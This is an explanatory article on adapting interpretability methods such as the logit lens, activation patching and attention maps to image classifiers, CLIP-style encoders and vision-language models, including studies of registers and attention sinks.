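# Applying activation patching, direct logit attribution and the logit lens to vision and vision-language models

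## What are these techniques, and what changes when the input is an image?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network do and how they combine to produce its output. Researchers developed most of its methods on language models, the networks behind chatbots. The logit lens converts an intermediate internal state into a list of likely next words. Direct logit attribution divides the final score of a word among the parts of the network that contributed to it. Attention head visualisation shows which positions in the input pass information to which others. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the network into another and measures how much the answer changes. Researchers have since applied all four to networks that take images: classifiers that name the object in a photograph, encoders that match pictures with captions,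 and language models that answer questions about a picture.

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on bringing these methods to non-experts, separates observational techniques from interventional ones. Observational techniques show what a model represents, while interventional techniques change an activation to show what the model uses. Of the three techniques, only activation patching is interventional. The distinction matters for images because the word "cat" may be readable in many places inside a network, even if the network's answer depends on only a few of them.

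### The transformer as a running sum

All the models in question are transformers. A language transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as *PatchLens* notes, needs four for "Colosseum"). It looks each token up in a table of vectors, the embedding. From then on every position holds one vector, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The layers never replace this vector, they only add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) has the update at layer $l$ in one line:

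$$x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads working in parallel, and a head does its job in three steps:

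1. It computes a value vector at every position, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. For each receiving position $i$ it takes a weighted average of those values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, $W_O r_i$, and adds the product to the residual stream at $i$.

The weights $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, come from comparing a query vector at the receiving position with a key vector at each sending position, and they sum to one for every receiving position. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' outputs and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as letting each head add its own contribution, which is why it makes sense to talk about the contribution of a single head. They worked out the theory on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they set layer normalisation aside. The additive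 structure carries over to full-sized transformers, where only normalisation makes the arithmetic inexact.

### The four techniques on text

Take the fragment "The dog near the trees", which a competent model continues with "is" and not "are".

The logit lens applies the model's final readout too early. A researcher takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer and treats it as though the remaining layers did not exist:

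$$\text{logits}^l = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^l)$$

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. On the example, it might give a jumble of words in the early layers, verbs in the middle ones and "is" near the end. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the method is reasonable because the stream is a sum of contributions from each layer and the map from stream to logits is approximately linear. These properties don't guarantee that an early layer encodes "is" along the same direction as the last layer, so an unreadable early layer may still hold the information. The tuned lens addresses this problem by replacing the bare readout with an affine map learned separately for each layer, as described in *MicroLens* (2026).

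Direct logit attribution applies the same readout to one component at a time. If component $c$ (a head, say, or an MLP) adds the vector $f_c$ to the final position, its direct effect on the logits is $W_U f_c$, as *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) sets out. Researchers mostly care about a contrast between two answers, so they project onto the difference between two rows of the unembedding:

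$$\text{contribution of } c = (w_{\text{is}} - w_{\text{are}}) \cdot f_c$$

Summed over all components, these contributions equal the model's logit difference, apart from biases and normalisation. The normalisation is a flaw because its scale depends on the whole stream, not on the component alone. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked how much this matters by measuring the same direct effects another way, altering only what a component sends straight to the output. The two sets of results differed in magnitude but otherwise agreed, which is reassuring, though only for one task in one model. A more basic limit is that the method counts only what a component adds directly to the output. A head that contributes only by passing a later head the information that the subject is singular will score close to zero.

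Attention head visualisation plots the weights $A_{ij}$ as a grid, with receiving positions as rows and sending positions as columns. If the row for "trees" is bright at "dog", the head has moved information from the subject to the position just before the verb. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes and how it writes that information to the receiving position, and the grid shows only where the information comes from. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) go further in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing research suggesting that attention patterns are often misleading.

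Activation patching needs two inputs and three runs. The clean run is on "The dog near the trees", and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run is on "The dogs near the trees", where the model should prefer "are". The third run, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as a third forward pass, uses the corrupted input again, except that at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the clean run. Then comes the measurement, usually the logit difference between "is" and "are". Suppose it is +3 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 0 on the patched run. On the usual scale,

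$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.5$$

so that one activation restored half of the behaviour. Repeating this over every head and layer gives a map of the places that matter. Copying in the other direction, from corrupted into clean, tests whether the model can do without the original activation.

Patching measures indirect effects as well as direct ones, so it can identify a head that direct logit attribution scores near zero. But the quality of the result depends on the pair of inputs. "Dog" and "dogs", for example, differ only in grammatical number and occupy the same position in the sentence, so every activation in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other.

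### Three kinds of model that take images

The simplest case is an image classifier built as a vision transformer (ViT). *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) describes its architecture. The model cuts the image into non-overlapping squares, flattens each one into a list of pixel values, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a patch token. It puts an extra learned vector, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence and adds position embeddings to record where each patch came from. The tokens then go through attention and MLP blocks with a residual stream, as in a language model. Finally, a classification head computes 1,000 logits from the class token alone, one for each class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos.

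Splitting a 224-pixel image into 32-pixel patches gives a 7-by-7 grid of 49 patches, and the class token brings the sequence to 50 positions. Each head's attention pattern is then a 50-by-50 grid of 2,500 weights. With 16-pixel patches, there are 196 patches, 197 positions and 38,809 weights per head. Smaller patches improve accuracy, as Joseph points out, but the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the number of patches. Patch size has no counterpart in text, and it limits how finely any of these methods can map the image.

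CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map into one joint space. Training pushes the vectors of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to classify a photograph, a user encodes several captions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the one whose vector lies closest to the image's. The intuition that CLIP should be easier to interpret than a plain classifier is unproven, according to Joseph. It comes from captions such as "the tabby cat sat on the window", which carry more detail than the label "tabby cat". DINO, a third type of image encoder, learns from unlabelled images and has no text encoder.

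A vision-language model, or VLM, joins an image encoder to a full language model. In the most common design, a small trained network called the projector maps the encoder's patch tokens to vectors of the size the language model expects. These visual tokens occupy positions in the input alongside the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 14-by-14-pixel patches. This gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 visual tokens, often many times the length of the question. The encoder's class token is not passed to the language model.

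Other VLMs, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, use cross-attention. The image vectors never enter the language model's sequence, and the text positions draw on them through extra attention layers. The language model therefore has no residual stream at image positions, so a researcher can't follow an image position through its layers and apply the logit lens to it, as is possible in LLaVA-1.5.

### Which assumptions fail

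Joseph compares vision interpretability to language interpretability seen in a fun-house mirror. The architecture is nearly the same, and every operation in the earlier formulas still runs, but the results may not be meaningful for images.

| What holds in a language model | Technique that relies on it | Classifier or CLIP image encoder | Language model inside a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input position is a known vocabulary item | Attention maps; logit lens | A patch has no dictionary entry | Words have entries, visual tokens have none |
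| The output is a score for every vocabulary item | Logit lens; direct logit attribution | 1,000 class names, or in CLIP whichever captions the researcher supplies | Still holds |
| Attention runs one way, from earlier to later positions | Attention maps; activation patching | Every position can attend to every other | Holds in LLaVA-1.5, though the encoder has already mixed the patches |
| One word can change while the rest stays fixed | Activation patching | No natural unit to swap | Holds for the question, not for the image |
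| Training makes every position predict something | Logit lens | Only the class token has a target | Only answer text has a target |

The missing vocabulary is partly a matter of size, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a typical older language model has 50,000 or so vocabulary entries, but a longer list would not solve the problem. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". An image patch has no fixed identity at any level, unlike a text token, which has one at the input. At the output, ImageNet's labels serve as a makeshift dictionary. CLIP allows a much larger one, but the researcher has to choose the words and can find only what is on the list. DINO supplies no words, so a researcher must first connect its representations to text.

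In language models with one-way attention, a token cannot receive information from later tokens, so if "dog" influences "trees", a researcher knows which way the information moved. In a ViT, a dog patch and a tree patch may have exchanged information in every layer, and by the middle of the network a patch token no longer describes only its own square. Joseph warns that the direction of information flow can be unclear, and that some findings from language models are no longer well defined. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. This definition doesn't carry over directly to images because "after" has no meaning on a two-dimensional grid where every position can attend to every other.

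Swapping inputs is probably the hardest step to adapt to images. Replacing one unit of a photograph with another can't turn one dog into two and leave everything else unchanged. Blanking out a region or adding noise is easy, but the resulting image is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the measured effect reflects both the loss of the object and the strangeness of the image. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the scarcity of mechanistic work on multimodal models to the lack of effective image-corruption methods.

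The last row of the table is easy to overlook, but it affects how to interpret logit lens results. A language model learns to predict the next token at every position, so it is reasonable to read a prediction from any position, even before the final layer. In a classifier, the loss depends on the class token alone, and patch tokens matter only through what they pass on to it, so training does not require the classification head to be able to decode them. The same is true of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, where the training loss covers only the answer text. A sensible word from the logit lens at an image position is therefore a finding about the network that needs an explanation, and if the output is nonsense, the information may still be there in another form.

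### Prisma

Tools were also an obstacle. Language researchers had TransformerLens, an open library that names every internal activation and lets the user attach a hook to it, a short function that saves or overwrites the activation as the model runs. All four techniques take a few lines of code with such hooks and much more without them. In March 2024 Joseph announced Prisma, which adapts the design to image encoders through a class named HookedViT. The first version covered standard ViTs, the small CLIP variant TinyCLIP and a video transformer, along with nine tiny ViTs for testing ideas with little compute. It came with notebooks for logit attribution, attention maps and patching, and with some early results: heads that follow the geometry of the patch grid, class predictions for single patches, and one head that, when patched, changed a prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". It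 did not cover VLMs, though Joseph mentioned Flamingo as a possible addition.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, describe a mature toolkit that provides one interface to more than 75 vision and video models, with hook names that match those of TransformerLens. They argue that a lack of accessible frameworks and pre-trained weights had held vision interpretability back, which is a plausible partial explanation. A shared interface makes it easy to run the same test on a classifier, a CLIP encoder and DINO, but it cannot supply a vocabulary for patches or a clean way to corrupt a photograph.

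Joseph's 2024 post called work on other modalities crucial for safety because advanced AI systems would be multimodal. One commenter found "crucial" an odd word when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, and compared the argument to insisting that research on building fusion plants cover many countries while basic feasibility was still the obstacle. The same commenter thought the work a reasonable bet as diversification. Another reader defended the project because image models do impressive things at a much smaller size than language models, and some image tasks have a known correct output to compare against. This reader added that pictures come with few ready-made concepts, which might break researchers of the habit of looking only for things they can already name. Joseph agreed, and suggested that language may be the special case, related to other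 modalities roughly as algebra is to abstract algebra. Joseph also mostly conceded the critic's point and said it might change how the project was presented. A further reply held that the aim is to understand models, not to win benchmarks, and offered in-context learning as something interpretability had already explained. That reply drew doubts, and the response that a method meant to be useful later should be able to beat existing methods on some test problem now. The critic's premise still looked fairly sound in January 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues saw "considerable distance to cover" before the field reached most of its scientific and engineering goals. But it is an argument about priorities, and only experiments can settle whether the techniques give true readings on images.

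## What does a map of attention over image patches show?

Attention head visualisation needs less adapting than the other techniques because an attention pattern is a square grid of weights whatever the input. In the small encoder with 49 patches and a class token, the grid is 50 by 50, with one row for each receiving position. The patches run in reading order, so patch 11 is to the right of patch 10, and patch 17 is directly below patch 10.

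That numbering makes the full grid hard to read. If a head copies information from each patch to the one below, the grid shows a stripe seven cells from the diagonal, which few people would recognise as "look one patch up". Researchers therefore often take a single row of the grid and rearrange it to match the image's layout. For the class token's row, they drop the token's weight on itself, arrange the other 49 weights in seven rows of seven, and overlay the result on the photograph as a heat map.

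Every row can be drawn as such a picture, so an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads yields 7,200 of them for one photograph. Published figures usually show only one. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice in defining the attention map as the class token's weights in the final layer, averaged over all heads. Averaging is convenient, but it can hide heads that do opposite things.

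Attention maps for image encoders also differ from those for language models. In a language model with one-way attention, half of the grid is empty, whereas in an image encoder every cell can hold a weight. Because images are two-dimensional, patches that touch in the image may be far apart in the sequence. Neighbouring patches are also often nearly identical. A photograph of a bird may contain thirty patches of plain sky, and a head that uses information about the sky could take it from any of them, so the exact patch it attends to may mean little.

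### Heads that follow the grid

Some heads seem to respond only to a patch's position. When Joseph used Prisma to inspect the first layer of a ViT, the attention patterns were strongly geometric, and three heads were named the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head. "Modulus" presumably refers to columns, because the numbers of patches in the same column leave the same remainder when divided by seven. Attention within columns therefore produces stripes seven cells apart.

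The flattened sequence doesn't mark corners or columns, so the encoder has only its position embeddings to locate patches, and training must have arranged these so that the patterns could form. Joseph's evidence is how the plots look, which doesn't establish what the heads do. But interpreting heads from their plots is safest in the first layer, because the patches have not yet exchanged information.

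### How a model learns left from right

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, built a model small enough to show where a positional pattern comes from and what depends on it. Each image is a row of ten pixels, and each object is a single pixel holding a number from 1 to 20. A caption states, for example, that 17 is on the left of 19. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder to match images with captions, as in CLIP. Two-object training images used only the first 15 objects, and the main test used pairs drawn from the other five.

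The analysis uses an image encoder reduced to one layer with four heads, without normalisation or MLPs. The class token's output then depends on a single round of attention, in which it receives a weighted sum of value vectors. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so if neither the weights nor the values depended on position, "17 left of 19" and "19 left of 17" would produce the same output.

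In the trained model, one head put most of its weight on the right-hand object, whichever object that was, and the other three put more weight on the left. Averaging the four maps would have obscured the difference between the two arrangements.

To find the source of the lean, Yamamoto and colleagues took apart the scores from which the weights come. Write each input as a content vector $e$ plus a position vector $p$, with $c$ for the class token and $j$ for a pixel. Up to a scaling factor, the score is the dot product of the class token's query and the pixel's key, which expands into

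$$
\begin{aligned}
q_c\cdot k_j ={}& W_Qe_c\cdot W_Ke_j + W_Qe_c\cdot W_Kp_j \\
&+ W_Qp_c\cdot W_Ke_j + W_Qp_c\cdot W_Kp_j \\
&+ b_Q\cdot W_K(e_j+p_j) + \text{constant}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $b_Q$ is the query's bias, a learned vector that does not depend on the input. The key's bias appears only in the constant, which is the same for every pixel and so has no effect on the weights. The four products of content and position accounted for 76% to 91% of the variation in scores, depending on the head.

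One of these products, $W_Qe_c\cdot W_Kp_j$, turned out to be a slope. It rises steadily from left to right in the right-leaning head and falls in the others, regardless of what the pixels contain. (The split on the class token's side is slightly arbitrary, since the class token is always the same vector in the same place. What matters is that the pixel's position enters the score separately from its content.)

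Suppose that content favours object 19 over object 17 by one point, and that the slope favours the right-hand place by three. With 19 on the right, the right-hand object wins by four points. With 17 on the right, it still wins, by two. In general, let $T$ be the advantage that one object has over the other because of its content, and $\Pi$ the advantage of the left place over the right. The left-hand object leads by $\Pi + T$ in one arrangement and by $\Pi - T$ in the other (a negative lead means that the right-hand object wins). The head prefers the same side both times only if these have the same sign:

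$$(\Pi+T)(\Pi-T) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |\Pi| > |T|$$

For objects that never appeared together in training, $T$ could be almost anything, so the slope has to be steep enough to outweigh it.

Yamamoto and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the slope. Setting this term to zero while the model ran hurt performance more than removing any other positional term, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell to nearly 0.5. The model still picked captions that named the correct two objects, but its choice of order was close to chance. A model trained on too few kinds of object to generalise had no slope. The intervention result matches the attention map, and the two together are much better evidence than a map alone.

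How far the mechanism extends is less certain. The slope also appeared when the same team placed two objects in 4-by-4 images, where the model reached 98% on unseen pairs, and it appeared in a small autoregressive VLM. But a version with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, learned the task without learned position vectors, so the slope is one of several solutions. Nobody has yet shown that a large encoder tells left from right in photographs this way.

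### A weight is not a contribution

Position also reached this small model's output through the value vectors. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the positional part of those vectors as well as the positional terms in the attention scores, accuracy fell the rest of the way to 0.5. An attention map could not have shown this effect because it doesn't include the values.

The omission matters in every transformer. What a head moves from position $j$ to position $i$ is

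$$A_{ij}\,W_OW_Vx_j$$

and the map shows only $A_{ij}$. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and an output vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and an output vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as much, though on the heat map it looks six times less important. In CLIP, maps built from the full contributions outline objects better than maps of the weights do.

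This caution matters because heavy weights and small contributions regularly coincide in language models. Attention collects on tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation or the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. One plausible reason is that each row of weights must sum to one, so even when a head has no useful information to move, its weight must go somewhere, and weight on a token that adds almost nothing has little effect.

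### Bright spots in empty background

Image encoders also have bright spots in their attention maps. The original DINO was popular partly because its attention maps followed the outlines of objects. Its successor, DINOv2, performed better on most tasks, but its maps had isolated bright squares in empty parts of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these squares to patch tokens whose output vectors were unusually long. In the largest DINOv2 model, most output vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but a separate group had much larger norms. With a cutoff of 150, this group made up 2.37% of patch tokens.

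These high-norm tokens separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They formed at patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, typically plain background. Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models to find out what the tokens contained:

| Test on a single patch token | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
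| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Classify the whole image, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Classify the whole image, aircraft types | 17.1% | 79.1% |

A token from what may be a patch of empty sky was enough to identify the type of aircraft in 79.1% of cases, not far below the class token's 87.3%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained encoders reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A bright background square in the attention map would then mean that the class token is mostly receiving this stored information rather than information about the sky.

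To give the encoder a separate place to store information, they trained new encoders with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the user discards at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three kinds of encoder, trained on labels, on captions or on images alone. One register was enough to clear the visible spots. In DINOv2, a method that locates objects from the encoder's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on a standard set of photographs. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the same method fell from 38.8% to 37.1%, so removing the high-norm tokens does not always make objects easier to find.

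Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated much of this work on more models and confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2, but corrected two generalisations. Darcet and colleagues had treated bright squares and high-norm tokens as the same thing, but in DINOv2-Large some squares were bright in the attention map without having an unusual norm. Model size also did not determine the number of high-norm tokens, since the smaller OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the larger OpenCLIP-H. The position test by Baxevanakis and colleagues gave more mixed results than their summary suggests. In OpenCLIP-B, high-norm tokens predicted their own position slightly better than normal ones did (8.19% against 6.76%), though both scores are too low for the comparison to show much.

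### Registers without training

Retraining an encoder takes a lot of compute, and a retrained encoder is no longer the model the researcher wanted to study. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided retraining by looking for the origin of the high norms. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the norms jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token then attended heavily to the same patches. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons had consistently large activations at those patches. The team called these register neurons.

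The procedure for moving a high-norm token is short:

1. Run many images and mark the patches whose norm exceeds a threshold.
2. Average every neuron's activation at those patches, in the layers before the high norms appear, and keep the neurons with the highest averages (ten, for OpenCLIP).
3. On a new image, copy each of these neurons' highest activation to a position of choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

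The high norm and the attention then both appear at the chosen position. Jiang and colleagues could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart, whereas editing random neurons had little effect. They also appended an extra token of zeros and moved the activations there to clear the spots from the image patches. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. When they set the neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the encoder depends on having these high-norm tokens somewhere.

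The method can also hide part of an image from the encoder. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes the name of another object on it, and such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving high-norm tokens onto the writing cut the success rate to 7.5%, close to the 7.6% achieved by painting over the text. This is stronger evidence than the linear probes that a patch loses its own content when it becomes a high-norm token, because here the loss changes the encoder's answer.

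Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's average attention into an outline of the object and compared it with outlines drawn by people. Cleaning the maps improved their appearance more than their scores. The overlap rose from 34.7 to 40.0 in OpenCLIP but only from 38.3 to 38.9 in DINOv2, and the share of correctly labelled pixels fell slightly in OpenCLIP.

A clean attention map can still explain the output poorly. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) examined four sizes of DINOv2 trained with registers. In the two smaller models, the class token's final attention went mostly to patches. In the two larger ones, more of it went to the registers, which a heat map of the image leaves out. If registers received 80% of the weight, for example, the map would show only the remaining 20%, without indicating that the rest was missing.

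Lappe and Giese then let the last attention layer draw on patches only, or on registers only, and compared each result with the normal output. For the small models, the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly, but for the largest, the registers came closer. In one example, more extreme than some others, the attention map looked exemplary, yet the vector collected from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's full attention output, so the two were unrelated. Attention maps can also misrepresent the output in models without registers, because the class token's own residual stream can carry information gathered in earlier layers. Lappe and Giese recommend building future encoders without registers, the opposite of what Darcet and colleagues advised. The two recommendations serve different aims, since registers improve the patch tokens but weaken the link between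 those tokens and the encoder's summary of the image.

### Visual attention sinks in VLMs

In a VLM, the usual map shows how much attention a word in the question or answer places on each visual token. The map for "banana" often highlights the banana, but it also highlights some unrelated patches. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *See What You Are Told* that in LLaVA-1.5-7B these patches stay in the same places whether the word is "knife" or "cup", so the cause had to lie in the visual tokens, not the words.

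They found it in a few coordinates of the vectors. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B is a version of LLaMA-2, whose start-of-text marker, a well-known attention sink, has extreme values in coordinates 1415 and 2533. The unrelated visual tokens had extreme values in the same two. Kang and colleagues turned this into a test by dividing the larger of the two values by the typical size of the vector's coordinates:

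$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates. A visual token with $\phi(x)\ge 20$ counts as a visual attention sink. Most sinks lie in the background.

To test whether the sinks matter, they blocked information from passing from the sinks to the text positions. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens caused a large drop. They also measured the length of the vector that each visual token adds to the text positions, which depends on the token's value vector as well as its attention weight. The sinks added much less than other visual tokens did. The brightest squares on a VLM's attention map can therefore be among the least important.

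Kang and colleagues then took 60% of the attention weight on sinks in heads that already concentrated on the image, and shared it among the other visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, but only from 78.5 to 78.6 on the broader VQAv2. Doing the same in every head reduced the scores to zero. This shows that sink attention is not simply spare capacity, but it doesn't prove that visual sinks are essential, since the procedure also took weight from sinks in the text.

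Two studies disagree on whether these sinks are the encoder's high-norm tokens, passed on through the projector. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the sinks are a different set of tokens, which begin to act as sinks only after layer 2, and that the language model makes little use of the encoder's high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues, however, saw the encoder's high-norm tokens leave bright spots in the attention of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. Adding their untrained register to the encoder removed the spots, while the average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The results may differ because the studies used different models and measures.

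The encoder's tokens would still be useful even if they received little attention. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that they carry coarse information about the scene and significantly affect a VLM's answers. Ablation experiments on LLaVA test this effect directly.

### Attention rollout

An older repair addresses a different weakness. Because patch tokens mix from layer to layer, heavy attention to a position does not mean that the pixels there were important. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed for language models in 2020, traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one grid $A^l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

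$$R=\tilde A^{L}\cdots\tilde A^{2}\tilde A^{1},\qquad \tilde A^l=\tfrac12A^l+\tfrac12I$$

Reshaping the class token's row of $R$ into the image's patch grid gives a map that includes indirect routes. If the class token places half its attention weight on patch 10, and patch 10 placed 0.4 of its weight on patch 3 in an earlier layer, that route adds to patch 3's score in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

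Rollout accounts for mixing between patches, but it uses only attention weights. It fixes the residual stream's share at one half in every layer, skips the MLPs, and averages across heads even when they have opposite roles. An attention sink that receives heavy attention in many layers therefore stays bright in the rollout map, even if its value vectors add almost nothing.

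## What can the logit lens read inside an image classifier?

In an image classifier, the logit lens can identify which class a piece of information relates to, while an attention map shows only where that information is. A standard ViT applies its class head only to the class token. Applying the head to patch tokens departs from its normal use, so the results need checking.

### A class name for every patch

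The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the image through the model and save the vector $x_i^l$ at patch $i$ after layer $l$.
2. Apply the final layer normalisation, as though layer $l$ were the last. This subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset.
3. Multiply the result by the class head's matrix $W_C$ and add its bias $b$ to get 1,000 logits.
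4. Name the patch after the class with the highest logit, or choose one class and colour every patch by its logit.

As a formula:

$$\text{logits}_i^l = W_C\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^l) + b$$

On text, the logit lens relies on different layers encoding an answer in the same way. Applying it to image patches also relies on a patch token encoding "cat" along the same direction as the class token. This is plausible because all tokens pass through the same weights, but training doesn't require it. A patch's content reaches the class token only through attention heads, whose value and output matrices could convert one encoding into another.

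Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that the class token and the patch tokens differ. The normalisation before each attention block pushed the cosine similarity between them down to around zero or below, while the patches stayed similar to one another. Some coordinates were large in the patches but near zero in the class token. The logit lens uses the model's final normalisation instead, so these results are only indirect evidence against a shared encoding.

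Applying the lens to the class token avoids the problem. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, did this with a ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning it on blurred or noisy photographs. Training on the heaviest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Under the lens, the fine-tuned models gave the correct class a higher probability from the middle or late layers onward, and the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer than before. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that such readouts measure how accessible a prediction is at a given layer and don't identify the layers that compute it, so these results don't show which layers produce the improvement.

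### Class information in seven classifiers

The most detailed early study of patch tokens is by Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They tested seven ViTs on ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlined objects, using five images per class. For each token they ranked the classes by logit and computed

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

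where $|C|$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the number that rank above the correct one. With 1,000 classes, first place scores 1, tenth place scores 0.991 and random guessing averages about 0.5. The mean score rose from layer to layer in all seven models, for patches as well as for the class token, though patches varied more.

A stricter measure is the share of patches that rank the correct class first. In the last layer the results were:

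| Model | Patches with the correct class first | Images with at least one such patch | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.7% | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ViT-L/16 (24 layers) | 72.6% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B/16, cleaner training labels | 78.5% | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| ViT-B/16 with a module that aligns all tokens to the classes | 79.6% | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| ViT-B/16 that averages patches instead of using a class token | 52.1% | 98.5% | 84.1% |
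| ViT-B/16 for CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 90.4% | – | – |

Vilas and colleagues infer from the third column that even a misclassified image often has the correct class in at least one of its patches. That is probably true, but the comparison with accuracy favors the patches, since a ViT-B/16 has 196 of them and the model makes only one prediction per image. Surprisingly, the averaging model has the lowest share of correct patches, although it is the only one whose head receives the patches directly, perhaps because only their average has to be right.

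To find out how patches acquire class information, the team blocked attention in ViT-B/32. When no patch could attend to any other, the share of correct patches fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance. This drop is not very informative, because blocking all attention between patches disables most of what the network does. A more specific test only stopped the patches from attending to the class token, and this changed nothing. The patches therefore build up class information among themselves rather than copying it from the class token.

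They also compared patches on the object with patches in the background. Object patches became identifiable in earlier layers, and in the last layer of ViT-B/32 they ranked the correct class first 71.9% of the time, against 56.2% for background patches. Removing the background from the input reduced the figure for object patches to 44.7%. With the object removed instead, 38.7% of background patches still ranked the correct class first, so ViTs evidently associate classes with their usual surroundings. A patch labelled "zebra" may also contain no zebra because some background patches hold high-norm tokens, which store information about the whole image.

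In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) had made a stronger claim. They applied the class head unchanged to each patch and concluded that every patch contains the same information after the last layer. The gap between 71.9% and 56.2% suggests that this is too strong. Their other experiment is more convincing. They kept the class token out of the network until the last layer, and the model still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. By then the patches hold most of the information the class token needs, and the token can collect it in one step.

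### What attention and MLP layers add

Vilas and colleagues used the same projection to compare attention and MLP blocks. They applied the class head to each block's input and output, and counted the tokens whose correct-class logit was higher in the output. The count was above chance for attention blocks at some stage in every model. It was mostly below chance for MLP blocks, with a peak near the second-to-last layer.

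The timing of that peak makes sense because the second-to-last layer's MLP is the last one that can influence the answer through the patch tokens. The last layer's MLP can still change a patch token, but no attention block follows it to carry the change to the class token. The averaging model fits this explanation, since its head receives the last layer's patches and its final MLP had the most influence on the tokens' predictions.

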